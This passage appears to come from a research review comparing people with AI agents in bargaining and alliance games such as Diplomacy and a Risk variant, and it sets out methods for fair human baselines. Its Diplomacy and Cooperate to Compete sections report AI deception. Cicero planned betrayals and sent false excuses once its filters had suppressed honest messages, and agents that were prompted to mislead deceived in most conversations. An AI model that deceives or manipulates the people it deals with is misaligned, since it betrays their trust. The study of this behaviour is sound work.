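| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 57.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 21.0 | 57.6 | 54.7 |

Sellers took 63 per cent on average, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute largely to sellers naming the first price. A study that used o3 only as a buyer and GPT-4.1 only as a seller would have recorded 47 per cent for o3 and 58 per cent for GPT-4.1, which could have made the weaker model look like the better negotiator. The students' property sale has the same flaw. The seller's advantage here doesn't show whether the roles in that sale helped or hurt GPT-5, because the students did not always speak first and the price limits were different.

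As a seller, o3 asked for about three times its minimum price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller and closed 95.6 per cent of its possible sales. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than the other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, but despite its quick concessions it got the smallest share and the fewest deals.

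Every model's instructions recommended ambitious opening offers and gradual concessions. The results therefore partly show how well each model carried out this advice, not only how it bargains by default. Shah and colleagues, who compared four language models with people, found that the models tended to open at the extremes anyway, whether their position was strong or weak, while people adapted to the situation. An extreme opening seems to work well for a model that can judge how much to concede afterwards, which o3 did better than the others in these tests.

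Pressure from o3 also led weaker models into losses. When no sensible deal existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5 per cent of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. A copy of o3 acting as the seller never did so. How reliably an agent keeps to its limit thus depends on its opponent. PieArena's screening would not have revealed this, because each model negotiated only with copies of itself.

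Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to bargain. Training them to imitate recorded negotiations roughly doubled the share they won but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 restored the number of deals but lost some of the gains, because the rewards encouraged closing a deal and treated a sensible refusal the same as a missed opportunity.

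*Agentic Interactions* makes the comparison missing from the property sale. It set up an experimental market in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same market. If anything, outcomes varied more when agents bargained. They also depended heavily on who had written the instructions, whereas in Anthropic's book market instructions mattered less than the model. The two findings are compatible if instructions written by many individuals differ more than the few sets that a research team tries. The human pairs provide a proper baseline for agents that bargain as their owners told them to, which is a different setup from GPT-5 bargaining with a researcher's prompt.

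## Making and breaking alliances: Diplomacy and Cooperate to Compete

A property seller with one buyer can only make a deal or walk away, but a player with several rivals can also ally with one against another and later change sides. Only one player can win, so alliances rarely last, and staying loyal for too long can hurt a player as much as breaking a promise too soon. Researchers have compared people and AI agents in two such games: Diplomacy, a board game from the 1950s, and a game designed for language-model agents in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill and colleagues, 2026).

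In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. The rules don't require them to keep any promises they make.

Players need allies because all units are equally strong. A lone army attacking an occupied region fails. If a second unit, which can belong to another player, supports the attack, it's two against one and the attack succeeds. A player short of units therefore has to persuade another player to help, and won't know whether the help is coming until the orders are revealed.

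### How Cicero turned a plan into a message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, November 2022) introduced Cicero, a Meta system that played Diplomacy online with people. Cicero was built specifically for Diplomacy and combined a small language model, trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games, with a separate planning program.

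Bakhtin and colleagues wanted the language model to do more than imitate the way players talk, so they tied each message to an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was writing to. They labelled every training message with the moves the two players seemed most likely to make after it, so the model learned which words go with which moves. During a game, the planner supplied the moves and the model put them into words. For example, if the plan was to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the message might ask for support into Bulgaria.

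Cicero went through these steps each time:

1. Predict what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. Choose Cicero's best move against those predictions.
3. Among the moves that the other player might plausibly make, pick the one that would help Cicero most.
4. Write several possible messages that fit both moves.
5. Discard any message that is nonsensical, contradicts the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

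The program recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version.

The predictions in the first step had to allow for both self-interest and habit. The planner assumed that each player chooses a way of playing, *π*, that maximises

*U*(*π*) = *u*(*π*) − *λ* × *D*(*π*, *τ*)

Here *u*(*π*) is how well the player can expect to do, *τ* is how people usually play in that position after that conversation, and *D* measures how far *π* departs from *τ*. The larger *λ* is, the more the model predicts that players will follow habit rather than do whatever benefits them most. Because *τ* depends on the conversation, a promise changes the prediction, but less so if keeping it would leave the other player much worse off.

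In one example, Cicero was playing France and had asked England to stop fighting. In one version, England agreed, the planner predicted an 85 per cent chance that England would withdraw, and Cicero pulled back too. In another, England replied that it couldn't trust France, the planner predicted an attack, and Cicero attacked first. In a third, England agreed on condition that France move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdrew its fleet but left the armies where they were, since moving them would have left France exposed.

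Experts checked messages from 126 game situations and found that 93 per cent fitted the plan. The figure was 83 per cent for a version of the model that was given the board state but not intents.

### Forty games against people who didn't know

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero averaged a score of 25.8 per cent, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

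A player's score is their share of each game. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), games ended after the game year 1908, and if nobody had won outright, each player's share was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. If the seven players finish with 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 270, so the leader gets 144 / 270, or 53 per cent, with 35 per cent of the centres.

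The comparison with 12.4 per cent slightly overstates Cicero's advantage. The seven players' shares add up to 100 per cent, so Cicero's 25.8 per cent left the other six with an average of about 12.4. In a game with only people, the average would be 100 / 7, or 14.3 per cent. Cicero scored 1.8 times that, which is still a very strong result over 40 games.

The opponents didn't know that one of the players was an AI, although the website told its users that it took part in AI research. Bakhtin and colleagues didn't reveal the agent because some players in an earlier experiment without messages had tried to identify it so that they could attack it. During the games, nobody said they suspected an AI was playing. The short turns probably helped hide the agent's odd mistakes, since people also make them when they are in a hurry.

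### How honest Cicero was

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero's messages as largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, disputes this. In one game, Cicero planned with Germany to betray England before it allied with England, so the betrayal can't be explained by a later change of plan.

Cicero's design helps explain how this could happen. The planner chose moves for the current turn only, and a model that imitated people supplied the moves for later turns. A promise about next year was therefore closer to what a human player might say at that point than to any move the planner had chosen.

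Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes another behavior in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero was about to attack a partner, the language model wrote messages that disclosed the attack, and the filters blocked them all as bad strategy, so the partner received nothing. If Cicero still planned to work with that player on the next turn, it would often open with a false excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", presumably because people in the training data say this after a silence. The controls that kept Cicero's messages in line with its moves didn't prevent these excuses.

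### Did Cicero win by talking?

A player can win at Diplomacy through persuasion or better moves, and the league scores don't separate the two. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) investigates which explained Cicero's success.

In the first 180 games, Cicero played all seven powers, but only three could send messages. In some games these three wrote normally, in others only their messages about moves were delivered, and in the rest each message was picked at random from an old game. Powers limited to messages about moves did best, gaining 0.2 more supply centres than those with random messages (plausible range −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

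So Cicero gained little or nothing from talking to copies of itself, but it may still have gained something from talking to people. All seven powers used the same planner, which probably predicted its own copies well without any messages, and people are harder to predict.

Players can also communicate through their moves. Zijlstra recalls playing Austria against Diplodocus, another Meta agent, in the version of the game without messages. Diplodocus, as Italy, entered Austrian territory and then repeatedly ordered its units to support Austria's, which served no purpose except to signal friendship. When Zijlstra started to cooperate and left some territory exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

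Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people, whom they recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 a game. Turns lasted ten minutes, and this time everybody knew AI players were taking part. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero won from 20 per cent of its seats and people from at most 6 per cent of theirs, compared with the 14 per cent expected if all players were equally good.

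The average number of supply centres at the end of the game allows a comparison within each role:

| Power | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero did better than people with all seven powers, although the result for each power is uncertain because people played England only five times and even France only 14 times.

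### Persuasion and broken promises in the 24 games

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before talking, and took Cicero's from its planner. If Germany plans to move to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany then moves to Sweden, that counts as successful persuasion. Agreeing to a move and then not making it counts as a broken commitment. Software extracted the moves from the messages.

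| Sender | Receiver | Persuasion attempts that worked (per cent) | Messages with a broken commitment (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1 | 1.5 |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0 | 0.6 |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Cicero was hard to persuade, whoever was writing to it.

People could usually tell which players were AI by the end of a game, and some of Cicero's trouble may have come from people ignoring its good suggestions because a machine had made them. They marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, against 7.1 per cent of messages from people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. People weren't good at spotting lies in general, and caught only five of the 45 that they admitted telling one another.

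People also lied more to Cicero. They marked 273 of their own messages to it as lies, and Wongkamjan and colleagues report this as 3.7 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for the 45 lies to people. But both percentages use all 7,395 messages that people sent, and more than twice as many of those went to Cicero. Divided by the messages each kind of partner received, the rates are about 5.3 and 2.0 per cent. People lied to Cicero between two and three times as often, not six times. (All these rates are far below those in PieArena, where a judge did the counting instead of the liars.)

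The count of broken commitments is the least reliable of these measurements. In a check of 4,792 messages, the software flagged 39, and experts agreed with only 20 of those flags. The software also checked only promises about specific moves, so it missed players who promised friendship and then attacked. Cicero probably broke commitments less often than people did, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

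The 24 games suggest that Cicero won mainly through its moves. People distrusted it and mostly ignored its advice. This finding may not apply to the 2022 league, because players there had no reason to think its messages came from a machine, and no one measured persuasion.

### General language models at the same board

Human players who talk more tend to do better. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated with gaining supply centres in the same game year, and discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. The talk may not cause the gains, though, since keen players probably write more and plan more carefully.

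They then gave language models the same game situations and compared the messages. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, but further training on human messages narrowed the difference. None of these models played against people, so the results show how closely they resembled people but not how well they would do in a game.

General models can now play the full game without Cicero's specialised components. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had various models play France and found that larger ones did better. The models broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept more of their promises to stay neutral, which are easier to keep. These figures are not comparable with Cicero's 0.8 per cent, which is a share of all messages, including the majority that contain no promise. The study also reports no results for people playing France.

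### A smaller game with secret objectives

O'Neill and colleagues wanted a game that depended less on reading a map than Diplomacy does. Their game is a four-player variant of the board game Risk, with about a dozen territories in four regions. The place names are invented so that a model can't draw on what it has read about Europe or famous openings.

Each player has a secret objective, such as controlling the south-west and the north-east, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players see only their own territories and the ones next to them, so information about the rest of the board is worth trading. On each turn, a player

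- places new armies;
- can open one private conversation, of up to eight messages;
- can attack neighbouring territories, with dice deciding the result; and
- has two support tokens, each of which puts an army on somebody else's territory.

Support tokens don't work on a player's own territory, and they expire at the end of the turn. A player therefore loses nothing directly by giving them away, but doing so strengthens a rival. In a sample game, Green warned Yellow about Red's position in the north-east, and Yellow agreed. Green then placed two armies on one of Yellow's territories, and Yellow added three more for an attack they had discussed. Yellow was still free to use those five armies against Green later.

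The agents had a simple scaffold. Before opening a conversation, the model wrote a private plan of one to three sentences, which it was shown again before each message. Its prompt also contained the game history available to it, including its own past reasons. Human players used a web page with a tutorial and could reread their old conversations.

### Forty people in 82 games

Forty people played 82 games in total, with three AI agents as opponents in each. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same 82 starting positions with an agent in the person's place, once using their "reference agents", which ran on a mix of six models, and once using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six. The models came out between April 2025 and March 2026.

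People won 41.5 per cent of their games, the reference agents 22.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.6 per cent. Four equally good players would each win 25 per cent, so the reference agents did about as well as we would expect if they were playing one another.

O'Neill and colleagues also used all the games to estimate each player's strength, defining the chance of winning as a player's strength divided by the total strength at the table. A person with a strength of 2 facing three opponents with a strength of 1 each would win 2 / 5 of the time, or 40 per cent. People therefore played as if they were about twice as strong as a typical opponent. They were estimated to be stronger than the three weaker models and roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

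The lead over the reference agents, 34 wins to 18, is hard to explain by luck with the dice. The three-point gap between people and Gemini could be luck, and 82 games are too few to show which was better. The 40 people came from one institutional setting and played about two games each, so they were beginners at this game, though the agents had no practice either.

### What people did differently

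| Measure | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that ended in a deal (per cent) | 73.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| Deals made without a counteroffer (per cent) | 56.3 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| Commitments per deal, both sides together | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.063 | 0.382 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
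| Promises kept (per cent) | 65.4 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Rivals approached for talks, out of three | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

People made fewer, simpler deals than the agents and haggled more over them. The paper gives two figures for the human deal rate in the first row, 73.5 per cent in its introduction and 83.5 in its results section. The detailed table in the appendix also has 73.5, so 83.5 is probably a slip. The agents agreed to nearly everything, and their deal rate was higher than either figure.

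The second row may overstate how often people accepted a first offer. O'Neill and colleagues say people accepted deals without a counteroffer 56.3 per cent of the time, but their measure counts a deal whenever either side accepted the other's proposal unchanged. Every human player was talking to an agent, and the agents accepted readily.

People and the reference agents differ most in how they promise support. People promised it in about one deal in 16 and received such promises about five times as often as they gave them, while the agents gave more than they received. Part of this gap could come from the way people write. GPT-5.2 listed the promises in each conversation and was told to count support only when a player named a number of tokens. It would therefore count an agent's offer of two tokens for a named territory, but not a person's message saying "I'll help you out there".

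People also kept fewer of their promises than language-model agents did, but the difference was significant only against Gemini 3.1 Pro. People kept 65.4 per cent and the reference agents 70.2 per cent, which is not a significant difference, although that doesn't prove the two were equally reliable. The first abstract of *Cooperate to Compete*, from April 2026, therefore overstates the result when it calls people significantly less reliable partners than language-model agents. The later abstract, for the ICML conference, corrects this by comparing only the best people with the best model.

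No game had more than one human player, so nobody knows whether these people would have treated each other the same way. They might not have, since Diplomacy players lied more to Cicero than to people. They probably knew that they faced AI agents, and may have bargained harder because of it, as the students in PieArena did.

### Two ways to win

People drove harder bargains and gave less away than the reference agents, but it's doubtful that this is why they beat them. Gemini 3.1 Pro won as often as people did while behaving in almost the opposite way. It accepted the most deals as offered, promised the most support and kept the most promises.

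People and Gemini did have one thing in common, which was that they moved between partners more freely than the reference agents. Both approached nearly two of their three rivals for talks in the course of a game, and both often talked to players whom they also attacked. O'Neill and colleagues measure this second habit with

separation = 1 − (sum of the smaller counts) / (sum of the larger counts)

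where the two counts for each rival are the number of attacks on it and the number of talks opened with it. Suppose a player attacks Blue four times and opens one conversation with Blue, and opens three with Green without ever attacking it. The smaller counts are 1 and 0, and the larger ones are 4 and 3, so the separation is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. A player who never attacks a negotiating partner scores 1.

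People averaged 0.85 and Gemini 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the reference agents. The reference agents tended to sort the other players into friends and enemies, which is a handicap in a game where the useful ally changes with the board. Gemini's games were the shortest, at about five rounds compared with seven for people and eight for the reference agents, so having more time doesn't explain why it reached more partners. This is only a pattern across three groups of players, and better judgement on the board could explain both the flexible alliances and the wins.

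A judge model found deception in 31 per cent of Gemini's conversations and 20 per cent of the reference agents' conversations, even though Gemini kept more of its promises. An agent can do what it said it would and still mislead its partner about its reasons. There is no comparable figure for people because the judge relied partly on the private reasons that agents wrote down before acting, which people did not record.

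### Teaching agents to bargain more like people

O'Neill and colleagues then changed the instructions of one agent at a time, using 162 starting positions that included the original 82. The agent won 22.2 per cent of games with its ordinary instructions.

Three of the changes to the agent's instructions were based on how the human players behaved. One made the agent ask for better terms, another made it seek more support, and the third made it more willing to mislead. The share of wins rose to 30.9 per cent with each of the first two and 32.7 per cent with the third. When told to ask for better terms, the agent made 51.5 per cent of its deals without a counteroffer, down from 68.5 per cent. When told to seek more support, it got about twice as many promises of support.

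The agent copied people least faithfully in its readiness to mislead. With the new instructions, the judge found deception in 83 per cent of the agent's conversations, up from 21 per cent, and nothing in the study suggests that people lied that often. People did break more promises than Gemini, but a player can make a promise sincerely and break it later because the situation has changed.

Two other changes tested whether alliances mattered. An agent that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3 per cent of its games, so talking mattered much more here than among copies of Cicero. An agent that kept the same partner throughout won 16.7 per cent. This fits the idea that flexible alliances help, but a drop of that size could be due to chance.

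The gains are less certain than they look. Each of the three would be statistically significant if tested alone, but O'Neill and colleagues tested five changes, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for that. All three gains are also measured against the same baseline, the 36 of 162 games that the agent won with its ordinary instructions. It would be expected to win about 40 if all players and seats were equal. If the agent was slightly unlucky in those games, all three gains look larger than they are.

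The opponents in these tests were always other agents, which are easy to press for better terms because they close more than nine deals in ten and usually take the first offer. People refuse more often and may remember who cheated them. According to Zijlstra, Cicero's excuse about the late message worked surprisingly well on human players, as long as Cicero didn't use it on the same person twice.

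## Design choices that make the comparison fair

A player's score on any social goal depends on the partner's behavior as well as the player's own, so a fair comparison starts with the choice of partner.

### Separating the player from the partner

The average score of player type *i* with partner type *j* can be written as

score(*i*, *j*) = *m* + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + *c*(*i*, *j*)

Here *m* is the average over all combinations, *a* is the player effect and *b* is the partner effect. The interaction, *c*, is what remains, such as when two copies of a model do unusually well together. The effects of each kind add up to zero.

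The goal scores that GPT-4 gave in the SOTOPIA study fill three of the four cells:

| | Human partner | GPT-4 as partner |
|---|---|---|
| Person playing | 6.15 | 5.95 |
| GPT-4 playing | 4.85 | missing |

With human partners, people score 6.15 and GPT-4 scores 4.85, a gap of 1.30 points. People score 0.20 lower, at 5.95, when their partner is GPT-4. If GPT-4's score also fell by 0.20 with GPT-4 as its partner, two copies of it would average 4.65. The overall average would then be 5.40, with player effects of +0.65 for people and −0.65 for GPT-4, partner effects of +0.10 for people and −0.10 for GPT-4, and no interaction.

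GPT-4 might score much higher when paired with another copy of itself. Suppose two copies averaged 5.65 because both compromise early. People would still outscore GPT-4 by 1.30 when the partner is human, but by only 0.30 when the partner is GPT-4.

Filling the missing cell, GPT-4 paired with itself on these 20 tasks, requires new conversations. Zhou and colleagues ran every pair of models on all 450 tasks, so such conversations should already exist, but GPT-4's average in them would be too low. The 20 tasks made the hard set because GPT-4 had scored badly or erratically on them, presumably in those same conversations.

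The partner effect can also change sign between tasks. A weak partner hurts an agent in cooperative tasks but helps it in haggling, where the weak partner concedes. In one cooperative SOTOPIA episode, GPT-4 and Llama-2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama-2 kept ignoring the question, even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both failed. Averaging over both kinds of task can hide two large effects that cancel out, so researchers should estimate the partner effect separately for each.

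A study that never mixes people with agents, such as the chip game, fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The difference between those cells is the sum of the player gap, the partner gap and any difference in interaction, and no analysis can separate them.

Larger groups need more combinations. In a three-player game, a player's two partners can be two people, two agents or one of each, so comparing people with one type of agent requires estimating six averages. *Cooperate to Compete* covers some of the combinations for its four-player game well, because a person and an agent each took the same seat against three agents. This shows how people and agents compare when the other players are all agents, but not how either would do when the others are all people.

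Roles also need to be balanced, with half the people assigned to each. This requires no extra resources. PieArena did it in its job negotiation but not in its property sale.

### Which people, and under what conditions

The result of a comparison depends on which humans took part, since an agent could beat one group and lose to another. The students in PieArena had just finished a negotiation course, the traders in the chip game came from an online platform, and the 40 players in *Cooperate to Compete* were students and faculty at the researchers' own university.

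*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also calls for the human scores, the time and resources people had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

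Every item on that list also applies to bargaining. Social experiments need three more items: who the partners were, what participants knew about them, and what participants stood to gain. These matter because partners, unlike chemistry questions, react to the participant.

Researchers sometimes skip the human test because the task looks easy. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, about simulated physical puzzles, warns against this because controls, reaction times or unfamiliar-looking objects can make a simple task hard for people too. The paper borrows the word "anthropofabulation" for exaggerating what humans can do, and cites bending a wire into a hook as a task that is harder than it looks. In a social scenario, people might struggle with a confusing chat window or a page of private instructions that is hard to remember.

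The psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes between performance and competence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his point that a score may not reflect the underlying ability because of how researchers give the task to people or machines. It also cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do. When two PieArena agents agreed on a contract but submitted slightly different terms, the failure may have been weak evidence of how well they negotiate.

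Firestone's remedy has three parts, according to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, which applies it to image recognition. Researchers should limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and adapt the task to whoever is taking it. In a negotiation they might

- cap the words in each message, since GPT-4 wrote almost three times as many per turn as people did in SOTOPIA;
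- have people negotiate by text, without the faces and voices they normally rely on; and
- let people accept a deal with a button while the model uses a command, as long as both commit to the same terms.

Such limits suit a study of ability. They can be wrong for a company deciding whether to let an agent handle its purchasing, because at work the agent can write as much as it likes and a human buyer can make phone calls. The limits should depend on the question being studied, and a result obtained under one set of limits may not answer a question that calls for different ones.

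A fair comparison also has to account for fatigue and practice. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people tire when they repeat a task, while algorithms don't. People also learn from one game to the next, unlike a model that starts every game afresh. The human players in *Cooperate to Compete* had a tutorial and the rules, but no tactical advice, and each played between one and six games. A single average over those games mixes beginners with people on their sixth attempt. Reporting first games separately from later ones would show how much experience affects the gap between people and models.

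Human participants' pay should depend on how well they do, as it did in the chip game but not in PieArena's lottery. Researchers can't pay a model in the same sense, so the goal written in its prompt has to serve as its incentive. If the prompt tells an agent to make as much profit as possible, but the human participants are told only to try to reach an agreement, the comparison is unfair because the two have different goals.

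A study should also compare averages with averages, or the best with the best. *Cooperate to Compete* compares all its human players with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of six models. The researchers chose Gemini based on its results in other games and then ran new ones for the comparison, so lucky wins in the earlier games did not inflate its score. However, the comparison is still between the best model and the average human player.

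### Telling people whom they face

People may change their play just because they think their opponent is an AI. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested this with 72 university students. Each student played in a group of three and picked a whole number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average won £3.

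If all three pick 30, the target is 20, so each would do better by picking a lower number. A player who expects the others to see this picks a number that is lower still, and this reasoning continues until they reach 0. A player who picks a low number therefore usually expects clever opponents.

The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 when told that their opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. The number who chose 0 rose from 3 to 11. Six of those 11 expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate and share the prize.

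The students were wrong about ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which had both picked 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes collected their answers two months earlier. The mistake didn't hurt the students' chances of winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both pick 50. The students couldn't see the models' answers when they chose, so the change in their choices must have come from something already in their minds rather than from the models' behaviour.

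The order of play might also explain the gap. Every student played against people first, and so had more time to think the game through before facing the models. In three of the four sessions, the relevant game against people came fourth or fifth in a series, so students had probably done some of that thinking already. In those sessions alone, the average gap shrinks to 4.1 points and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.153). Barak and Costa-Gomes could have settled this by having half the students face the models first.

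The instructions first said that the opponents were "anonymous participants from this session" and then asked students to suppose that these opponents were language models. Some students may therefore have treated the language-model opponents as hypothetical.

The average also combines opposite reactions. Half the students chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average, but more than a third chose higher numbers, by about 7. Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute much of the change to the 12 best strategic thinkers. That claim depends on few people, and the paper is inconsistent about how many of them chose 0 against the models. Its figures imply four in one place and six in another.

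The experiment therefore makes it plausible, but not certain, that the label alone changes how people play. Consistent with this, people in Diplomacy lied more to Cicero than to one another once they knew that AI players were taking part. Both results provide little evidence about what people expect from the models of late 2026.

Hiding the agent's identity suits a study of negotiating skill because it keeps prejudice out of the score. However, such concealment may be rare in practice if companies have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. With disclosure, the score includes whatever people do differently because of the label, which makes it more useful to a shop that wants to know how its labelled sales agent will perform.

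Researchers can separate the effect of a partner's behavior from the effect of what participants believe about the partner by varying the partner and the label independently. Some participants would play with a person and others with an AI agent, and within each group, some would be told their partner was a person and others that it was an AI. Comparing participants who had the same type of partner but different labels would show the effect of belief, while comparing those who had the same label but different types of partner would show the effect of behavior. However, this design requires telling half the participants something false, which many economics laboratories forbid.

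As a workable compromise, Akata and colleagues told participants that their partner could be a person or an artificial agent, then asked them to guess which it was. Asking for a guess is useful even in a study that conceals the partner's identity, because an agent's long messages may reveal that it isn't a person.

In the number game, the students were told exactly which models they faced, but the prompt to the models mentioned only "anonymous players". A model might choose differently if it knew that its opponents were students, so each side should get the same kind of description of its opponents.

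### Goals people choose and goals they are given

In most experiments, researchers assign each participant a goal. For example, a SOTOPIA player has to buy an antique chair for $80, whether or not they like antiques. A person and an agent can then pursue exactly the same goal, and researchers can calculate payoffs from it. But a person with no interest in the chair has little reason to bargain over the last $5. Paying participants according to their results gives them a reason to pursue the assigned goal.

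Agents that act for real people must also find out what those people want. In Project Swap, Anthropic asked employees in six offices to bring a book to give away. Each had a short chat with Claude about their reading, and an agent then traded on their behalf with other people's agents. Participants also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how accurately the agent represented their tastes.

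The agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the person's on 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. However well it negotiated, an agent choosing between two of the books would have picked the one the person liked less about four times in ten.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A study of bargaining alone would have missed this. If an agent wins a book it believes is its owner's second choice, but the owner ranked it seventh, the trade is a success by the agent's list and a failure by the owner's. Scoring the trade against both lists shows how much the agent lost through poor bargaining and how much through a poor briefing.

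People's goals can also include things that no payoff formula covers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier market of this kind, participants used an opening interview to specify their items, their asking prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. One participant asked for an exasperated style, so an agent that got a good price in a cheerful tone would have ignored part of its instructions.

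To add a human baseline, researchers could let some participants trade for themselves in the same market as the agents, and judge every result against a ranking each participant made privately beforehand. These participants would have a large advantage because they already know their own preferences, while an agent has to learn them through an interview. The comparison should keep this advantage, though fair comparisons usually remove such differences, because people give it up when they send an agent.

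### Tasks that favour one side from the start

Choosing tasks on which a model fails, as the SOTOPIA study did, favours people in the comparison, and choosing tasks on which people fail would have the opposite effect. Researchers can prevent both biases by choosing the tasks before seeing any scores. If human time is too expensive for the full set, a random sample of it gives an unbiased answer. A set of hard tasks can be a useful addition if it is drawn equally from tasks that people find difficult and tasks that models find difficult.

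The task may also have appeared in the model's training data. Language models are trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, Diplomacy and many classroom exercises, so a score on a familiar game may reflect memory of published advice. One precaution is to invent place names, as *Cooperate to Compete* does. A researcher can also give a known exercise new numbers and a new setting, run both versions, and measure how much the model's score drops.

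Familiarity with a game doesn't always help a model play it well. The number game that Barak and Costa-Gomes used has been standard in experimental economics for decades, yet ChatGPT 3.5 confused it with the "centipede game", a different game, and gave a poor answer. Human participants may also know the task, so a study should ask them whether they do. Five of the 72 students said they had come across that game or something like it.

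A model that writes the test scenarios may also gain an advantage, because the scenarios may suit its way of talking. GPT-4 drafted SOTOPIA's scenarios, played in them and scored the results, although the 20 hard tasks, if anything, put it at a disadvantage. Using another source for at least some of the scenarios would show whether they favor the model that wrote them.

### Equal information and equal advice

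Either people or agents may get more help with arithmetic or memory, and the effect can easily be mistaken for a difference in character, as may have happened in the chip game. The students in the number game had an on-screen calculator with a button for multiplying by two-thirds, while the models answered from a plain prompt. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the agents had the advantage because they saw the private reasons they had written for earlier moves, while people had to remember theirs.

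The surest check is to publish the humans' and agents' instructions side by side, which makes even small slips visible. In *Cooperate to Compete*, for example, the agents are told they will get two extra armies for eliminating a rival, but the paper's table of settings lists three.

Advice is harder to equalise than information. A scaffold that makes a model note the other side's priorities resembles a coach who tells a student to do the same. In PieArena's job negotiation, the students had coaching and GPT-5 had a scaffold, so the result can't show how much either kind of help improved performance. A study could measure both effects by comparing people with and without coaching, and agents with and without the scaffold, all facing the same partners.

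Comparing a carefully prompted agent with people who have read only the rules tests the prompt as much as the agent. In *Cooperate to Compete*, adding one sentence that told an agent to use deception when necessary raised its share of wins by 10.5 percentage points. That estimate is shaky, but if it is roughly right, the gain was about half the human lead over the reference agents. The human players got no such sentence. The obvious remedy is to give people the same advice in writing.

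Some scaffolds do things a person couldn't do with any advice, such as generating and comparing many possible replies within seconds. A study can include these scaffolds as long as it describes the result as a comparison between people and the model together with its scaffold.

### When a judge's errors differ between people and agents

A payoff formula treats everyone alike. A judge model may not, and an error that is the same for both sides does no harm to a comparison, while one that differs goes straight into the result:

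measured lead = true lead + error on people − error on agents

In SOTOPIA, the measured gap between people and GPT-4 depended on who judged them. Among players who faced a person, human raters scored people 0.80 points higher than GPT-4. When GPT-4 was the judge, it scored people 0.10 points higher than the human raters did and GPT-4 players 0.40 points lower, which widened the lead to 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 1.30 points. With the human ratings as the standard, the judge added 0.50 points, more than a third of the measured lead.

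A correlation would not reveal this. Researchers need to know the average error for each kind of player, so they need human ratings of a random sample from both AI agents and human players.

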